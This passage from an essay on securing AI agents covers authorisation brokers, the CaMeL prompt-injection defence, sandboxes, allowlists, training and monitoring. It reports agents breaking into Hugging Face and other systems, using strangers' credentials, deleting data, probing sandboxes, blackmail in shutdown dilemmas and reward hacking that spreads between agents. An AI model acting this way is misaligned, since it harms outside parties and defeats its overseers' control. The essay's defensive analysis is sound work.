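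*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the common types of credential and finds none sufficient alone. A fixed key can't include the task's purpose or an expiry date. A token can prove who holds it but not that the holder is using it for the right task. The paper recommends combining several types, which is sensible but gives a team more to configure correctly.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

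A broker checks the requests an agent makes. CaMeL, a system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), also limits how the agent forms those requests. It is designed to defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a document or email that the agent will read.

CaMeL divides the agent between two models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program that calls the tools. The second model reads the documents and extracts the facts the program needs, but it can't call any tools. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line. For a request to send Monday's meeting notes to the client whose address is in them, the plan might be:

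```
notes = read_file("Monday meeting")
address = extract(notes, "the client's email address")
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the record. Here the address's record shows that it came from the notes, and the notes' record lists the people who may see them. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the tool's policy. An email policy might require every recipient to already have permission to read the contents.

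Suppose an outsider has slipped a false address into the notes. Nothing in the notes can add or reorder steps in the plan, because the planning model has never seen the notes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this control-flow integrity. But the plan's last line would still use the false address, and the fixed plan alone would send the notes there. The policy blocks the email because the false address isn't on the list of readers. It would also block an email to the real client if she wasn't on the list, unless the user approved it.

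Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, chat, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version of their paper reported 67% for CaMeL.

The 77% measures usefulness, not the share of attacks that CaMeL blocked. The security claim rests on how the interpreter works, which is better evidence than a low attack success rate on a benchmark because it doesn't depend on the test having included the right attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also points out that AgentDojo's checker can miss a planted tool call that ran if the attack as a whole didn't reach its goal. CaMeL's security does depend on its policies, since it can't block a harmful flow of data that they permit.

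CaMeL only partly protects against an agent's own choices. Its fixed plan would help a lot when an agent meets an obstacle, as OpenAI's spreadsheet agent did. With a plan written beforehand, that agent's failed attempt to open the files would have produced an error, and the plan would have included no later step to explore. But if the planning model may write a new plan after each error, the agent regains some freedom to explore.

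The policies help less, because CaMeL trusts its planning model. They mainly check whether a value came from an untrusted source, and they treat an address that the planning model itself wrote into the plan as trusted. If the planning model decided at the outset to use someone else's account, the interpreter would carry out that decision unless a policy forbade the action regardless of its source. A designer worried about instrumental routes would need to write such policies.

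Much agent work also can't follow a plan written before any results are seen. A programmer fixing a bug has to read the error message before deciding what to do next. A related system, Fides, allows more adjustment by calling its planning model again after every step while hiding the content of tool results. Agents that operate a computer by clicking are harder still to control, because whether a click should be allowed depends on what is on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this by constraining the agent's choices between branches of a plan and checking the resulting web requests. These measures still can't cover every channel or every meaning an action may have.

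### Operating-system sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents need the freedom that CaMeL takes away, so their makers mostly limit where the agents can act. By default, Claude Code can read files and run a few harmless commands, but it needs the user's approval to change a file or run any other command. With its sandbox, the user sets boundaries once and the agent works freely inside them.

The operating system enforces these boundaries on the agent's commands and on any program those commands start. The agent can read and write in its working directory but can't modify files elsewhere. Its network traffic must go through a proxy that allows only approved domains and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic argues that either limit is weak without the other. An agent with open network access could send out secret keys, and one that could change any file could weaken the sandbox.

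In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for something harmful and the sandbox removes 840 of the harmless ones. The harmful request is then one of 160, and the user has more time to read each. This improves safety as well as convenience, provided the sandbox doesn't let the harmful action through without a prompt. However, the 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents.

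Such a sandbox might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. The token was in the project's files, which a coding agent must be able to read. The proxy would have asked the user before the deletion only if nobody had approved the hosting company's domain, and developers who deploy through that company probably would have. The sandbox controls access to files and domains, so it needs something like the GitHub proxy to distinguish a safe request from a dangerous one to the same domain.

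### Whether a list of allowed actions would have approved the Hugging Face attack

Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, doubts that checking each action is enough. On the day OpenAI disclosed its role, Mogull wrote in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026) that an allowlist of actions would have "happily approved every single step", because "it's the trajectory that was the attack". Williams accepts this as a gap in the case for brokers. Mogull's claim can be checked against the detailed timelines released later.

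| Step | What a list of allowed actions would have done |
|---|---|
| Fetching packages from the shared service | Approved it, since the exception existed for this |
| Sending that service requests that exploited its flaws | Approved them if it listed only destinations, but perhaps not if it listed the exact kinds of request |
| Connecting directly to the internet | Refused, as OpenAI's network controls did on July 9 |
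| Using strangers' accounts and credentials | Refused, but by then the agents were acting from machines where OpenAI could not check |
| Connecting to Hugging Face's main database | Refused, as Hugging Face's own rule did |

Mogull's claim is wrong if taken literally, because a list of allowed connections blocked two of these steps. Williams summarizes the supposedly legitimate steps as requesting a credential, querying a service and chaining a zero-day, but nobody would put chaining a zero-day on a list of allowed actions.

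Mogull's case is stronger against the lists that companies actually write. Many of them permit "run a command" or "make a web request", and almost any attack consists of commands and web requests. A more specific list would have blocked more, but it couldn't have stopped an agent from exploiting a flaw through an ordinary-looking request. The fourth row also shows that a list protects only the places where someone enforces it.

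Harm can also come from actions that are each acceptable alone, and checking requests one at a time would not catch it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that hands the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. The same can happen when a purchase times out and the agent tries again, unaware that the first attempt succeeded.

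### Checking sequences of actions

To catch such combinations, the program that checks requests has to keep a record of earlier ones. It might block an agent from sending anything outside the company once the agent has read a confidential file, or count all purchases made under one permission. For the shared limit, Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving an item before buying it, with the check and the reservation in one indivisible step so that two helpers can't both take the last one. If an order's outcome is unknown, the item stays reserved until the shop confirms what happened.

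Several research systems check an agent's actions against a record of earlier events. *Bounded Agents* (Zhou and Zhang) describes a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Others match patterns in a graph of past events. All of these systems can check only the events they record, so their history is incomplete when an agent acts through a program they don't monitor.

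It is also hard to write rules that list every permitted sequence. With 20 kinds of permitted action, an agent can put together 20¹⁰ different sequences of ten steps, or about 10 trillion, so nobody can list the good ones individually. Designers therefore tend to list bad combinations and allow the rest, which gives up the main advantage of default deny. CaMeL avoids this by fixing one sequence for each task, which makes the agent less flexible. For other agents, rules about sequences are best added to tight limits on single actions, and Mogull also asks for both.

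### Authorising a purpose

Williams proposes a larger change, that "authorisation has to move from who's asking to what they're trying to do". An agent in a security test could then search public lists of known flaws but could not exploit a production database, however well it reasoned.

However, a program can check an agent's requests but can't observe their purpose. If it asks for the purpose, it gets only the agent's account. Claude Mythos 5 would presumably have described its malicious change to a real software project as part of the exercise, since it had concluded this in its reasoning. Williams's examples are really actions with particular targets, which a broker can already check.

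*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a more workable version, in which the user's written task states the purpose and is itself the authorisation. "Pay Bob $100" would permit one transfer of that amount to Bob, and the permission would then end. Under OAuth, the standard behind most screens where users decide whether an app may use an account, a bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so a user who wants one payment has to permit transfers in general or give up.

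This should work well when the user names the object, the recipient and the amount. It helps much less with a task like "fix the failing test", where the user doesn't know which operations the job will need and so can't have authorised them in detail.

The agent may also find information that seems to extend its authority. Zhou and Zhang separate evidence from permission, so the agent can look up Alice's address in a trusted directory, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't make him a permitted recipient. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run commands at Hugging Face until another agent posted "GO". A broker that accepted approvals only from named people would have ignored that message.

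### What national cyber agencies advise

Government guidance recommended many of these controls before the summer's incidents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Credentials should expire when the job ends. A central program should check identity and permission at every request, because an agent may otherwise keep relying on a decision made at start-up. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action.

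The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points on July 24, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, and added that organisations should increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence in it grows. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice on August 20, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises. The centre recommends default deny where possible, a separate identity for each agent and short-lived credentials, and warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model. The news site DIGIT reports that the centre considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice for particularly risky work.

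The agencies broadly agree with the design principle, but the restriction to low-risk tasks is hard to apply. Most people would have called the PocketOS agent's job low-risk, because the danger came from a token unrelated to the job. A company would do better to rate the risk by what the agent could do with everything it can reach. The British advice comes close to this by including keys and logged-in sessions in an agent's potential "blast radius".

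### The cost in usefulness and attention

The May guidance puts containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Companies that bought agents to save time may not accept that for long, and people who find a control too slow tend to try to work around it. NIST expects users to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

Human approval is the control that loses effectiveness fastest with use. NIST compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which a criminal sends a user so many confirmation requests that the user eventually approves one. An agent that constantly asks for access can create the same habit even when no attacker is involved. The five-country guidance calls for approval of high-impact actions such as deleting critical records or opening outside connections. This is reasonable if such requests are rare, but if an agent opens outside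 connections all day, people would start to approve them automatically.

Zhou and Zhang suggest asking less often by letting one approval cover all the operations that carry out the same decision. They also want agents to look for a plan that needs less access before requesting more. If Π is the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) the access that plan π needs, and G the access the agent already has, the agent should look for

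π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G.

For example, an assistant might be able to produce a report by analysing the approved records on the company's own computer instead of sending a larger set to an outside service. Only the outside service requires a new permission. A system that first picks the outside service and then trims its permissions to the minimum needed to use it would technically satisfy least privilege but still disclose more than the task required.

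When no plan fits within the existing permissions, Zhou and Zhang would have the system request a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user what to do. Any request for more permissions should go to someone who can grant it, and the agent should be able to pause without failing the task while it waits.

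## How far training, instructions and monitoring can be relied on

A broker can refuse a request that goes beyond the task, but it can't check whether a permitted request is wise. An agent with permission to email customers can send them false information, and one with permission to edit a shared file can ruin it. Only the agent's own judgement, or someone watching the agent, can prevent that kind of harm.

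This is one reason to shape the model's choices as well as its surroundings. Another is that designers miss things, as the summer's incidents showed. A barrier blocks one route, but a model inclined to stay in bounds may also decline routes its designers never thought of. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". One of its models did so when it recognised a real company and stopped, though nothing outside the model would have stopped it.

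A trustworthy model is also more useful, because a company can safely give it more access. How much more access depends on how often the model misbehaves and how well anyone can measure this.

### What a prompt can do

The most striking result in favour of instructions comes from a test OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face. The test measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when it replaced the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with its products' harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The system prompts for Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

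OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the Codex setup in another. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed. It published neither the starting rate nor the number of runs, which are needed to judge a claim of this size. If half the runs went out of bounds at first, a 100-fold cut would leave 0.5%, and OpenAI would need about 600 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate was below that.

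Still, a prompt takes almost no effort to write, so even a much smaller effect would justify using one. A prompt also suits capability tests better than a filter does, because a filter that blocks hacking hides what the model can do, while an instruction to leave third parties alone shouldn't stop the model from hacking the permitted target as well as it can.

Anthropic now asks testers to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If someone leaves the connection open, that instruction still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and can mislead the model, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

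How recently the model read an instruction also matters. Anthropic replayed its incident with Claude Mythos 5 from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when it had done one turn of work since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns.

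These replays began after the model had already gone astray, so a clear rule at the start of the task might work better than the 40% suggests. But the original run lasted 1,881 actions, and by the end an instruction in the first message would have been far back. It seems worth having the software that runs the agent repeat the scope before each risky action, though a reminder that the model ignores one time in ten is still a poor substitute for a closed connection.

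### What training can change

Training can instil a habit that doesn't depend on someone remembering to write the right instruction, but it is hard to make the habit carry over to situations the training did not include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown.

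Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. About 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the test.

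The advice conversations also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test, by contrast, raised the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to refuse a list of known routes could end up with one that passes every test of those routes but is no safer on others.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Most of their experiments used smaller or older models, and they say that a perfect score on their tests does not guarantee safety. Anthropic had applied the techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a company it recognised as real.

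In another experiment, Anthropic tested what happens when training does reward cheating. It trained a large model in 80 real training environments where earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. It then put the model through simulated security exercises based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did not behave nearly as badly.

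In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, the model trained to cheat attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs. Anthropic ran eight of its ordinary models, including Mythos 5, on the same exercise, and none attacked the company. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because all 80 training environments were flawed, whereas in April Anthropic had flagged only a little over 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training was the only cause.

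Checking training tasks is a safety measure as well as a way to get better scores. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Going back to an earlier version removed the habit before it could become stronger.

Developers can also add tasks that reward restraint. Anthropic continued training an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks and scored it for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. OpenAI is similarly rewarding agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

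Newer Anthropic models also try to cross sandbox boundaries less often in ordinary software work. In simulated coding tasks that were impossible without crossing the boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that cleaner training environments explain much of the difference but has not confirmed this.

### Knowing whether the training worked

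A fall from 59% to zero is reassuring only if the test predicts how the model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic's audits before release did not predict that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The model trained on 80 flawed environments poses a similar problem, because it appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader.

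Anthropic relies heavily on such assessments when it argues that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the judgement that the models are not misaligned in this way.

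Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic would detect an increase in the risk with its methods.

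The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says there were no redactions and no changes to its conclusions. The review covers catastrophic risks, so a designer can't use it to estimate how often a coding agent will use an access token it happens to find. But if models are safe today mainly because their abilities are limited, that protection will weaken as they become more capable.

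### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually test a model alone, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how much this difference matters in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to accept a failure or report the fault.

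In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Under the same rule, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests this is because an accepted cheat looks like permission and any visible cheat shows other agents a method that works. A sentence in the prompt can also suggest permission. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated, although their instructions forbade it. This is another reason to be careful when describing the environment, since even a true description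 can weaken a rule elsewhere in the prompt.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Claude Opus 5.5 was a clear exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating is therefore not inevitable, and differences in training may explain part of the gap between models. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, used a single kind of task, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating on a faulty test is also a much smaller step than attacking another company.

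The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports a case of cheating that nobody had planted. One agent working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the program that checked them. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs there while looking for good techniques, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

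It is less clear how much the message board changed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who joined may have been unusually easy to persuade. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees. They make it plausible that the board drew in agents that would have behaved better alone, but they can't show how many.

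A low rate of misbehaviour in a lone agent is not a safe estimate of the rate in a group. Keeping agents' workspaces separate helps preserve the good behaviour they learned in training. Where agents must share their work, someone should remove known cheats from the record instead of just marking them as rejected.

### One bad run among 141,006

Even without any spread, rare misbehaviour adds up over many runs, which limits what a better prompt or better training can achieve. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model goes out of bounds in one run out of 10,000. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. If p is the chance of a bad run and N the number of runs, the chance of at least one bad run is

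1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance per run (illustrative) | Expected bad runs in 141,006 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | More than 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 | About 13% |

The second row is a 100-fold improvement on the first, which is very valuable because it replaces about 14 expected incidents with a 13% chance of one. But that chance is still too high if the incident could be a break-in at another company, and a developer that ran ten times as many agents would face a chance of about 76%.

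Actual rates can be much higher when the task and environment are unfavorable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. Even if a better prompt had cut that rate 100-fold, to about 0.2%, there would have been an 88% chance of at least one run with unsanctioned actions in 1,000 runs.

The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that every run has the same chance of going wrong and that one run's result doesn't affect another's. Runs that share a broken task tend to fail together. Suppose the average failure rate is one in a million, but failures always affect whole groups of 100 runs. The chance of any incident among the 141,006 runs then falls to about 0.14%, but an incident would involve 100 agents. Failures that spread from one agent to another are worse, because the spread makes an incident larger without making the first failure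 less likely.

### Monitoring as a third approach

Monitoring gives a person or another program a chance to intervene, but it does not change what the agent tries to do or close any route beforehand. OpenAI says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That would probably have been enough time to protect Hugging Face, though perhaps not the Modal customer whose application the agents took over on July 9. But the estimate comes from a known attack, and OpenAI had already used what it learned from that attack to make its monitor better at recognising such behaviour. The estimate is therefore a weaker guide to how early the monitor would detect something new.

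The monitor also has to be running. In July, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym runs. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for any use of its Astra models with tools. A company can easily overlook a workload that seems temporary or belongs to another team, so the safest arrangement is to block any run from starting without a working monitor, just as Hawk blocks a strict test from starting without the required isolation.

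An alarm then needs a quick response. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, on top of the 30 minutes they have to rule out a false alarm. An hour is fast enough with a day's warning, but it would have been too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Staff also have to recognise what they are seeing, which they failed to do on June 27. OpenAI is working on a system to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

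When an action takes only seconds, the monitor has to assess it before it happens. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It uses a similar monitor in training, modified so that models have no incentive to learn to avoid it. OpenAI's auto-review mode for Codex has a second model check any tool call that needs elevated permissions. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

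No monitor catches everything. When Anthropic tested several on its first three incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but two older systems would each have handled only two of the three.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags one good run in 1,000. With 14 bad runs among 141,006, it would raise about 14 correct alarms and 141 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. A security team could review that many, but after a long series of false alarms, people can learn to dismiss the real one. A system that automatically ended every flagged run would also interrupt about 141 legitimate ones.

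### When one approach fails

To combine all three approaches, suppose the model attempts a harmful route in one run out of 10,000, a barrier stops 99% of attempts, and a monitor stops 90% of the rest before they do harm. These rates are again illustrative, and suppose also that the three fail independently.

| Situation | Expected harmful runs in 141,006 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All three work as assumed | 0.014 | 1.4% |
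| The monitor is not running | 0.14 | 13% |
| Someone has left the barrier open | 1.4 | 76% |
| The model attempts the route in one run out of five | 28 | Almost 100% |

The last row uses roughly Mythos 5's rate at AISI. It is the worst row because the model's restraint has the lowest failure rate in the example, so losing that restraint does the most damage. Developers should therefore work hard on the model's behaviour. But they know least about this failure rate, and a broken task or a bad example from another agent can raise it sharply.

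A barrier is most valuable in that situation because it can keep working however often the model tries. A connection that doesn't exist can't be used at all. If someone has left a route open by mistake, the model's restraint may be outsiders' only protection. If the barrier and the model's restraint both fail, a monitor can still shorten the attack, as it did at Hugging Face and AISI.

Monitoring can also reveal that another safeguard has failed, so that staff can repair it. Anthropic's open connection went unnoticed for six months because nobody was looking for it. A model that declines to use an open route without reporting it, as some of OpenAI's agents did, doesn't alert staff to the failure. Developers could train agents to report open routes as well as decline them, and give them a working channel for those reports. Opus 5.5's reports of the faulty test suggest that this can work, at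 least in a simple case.
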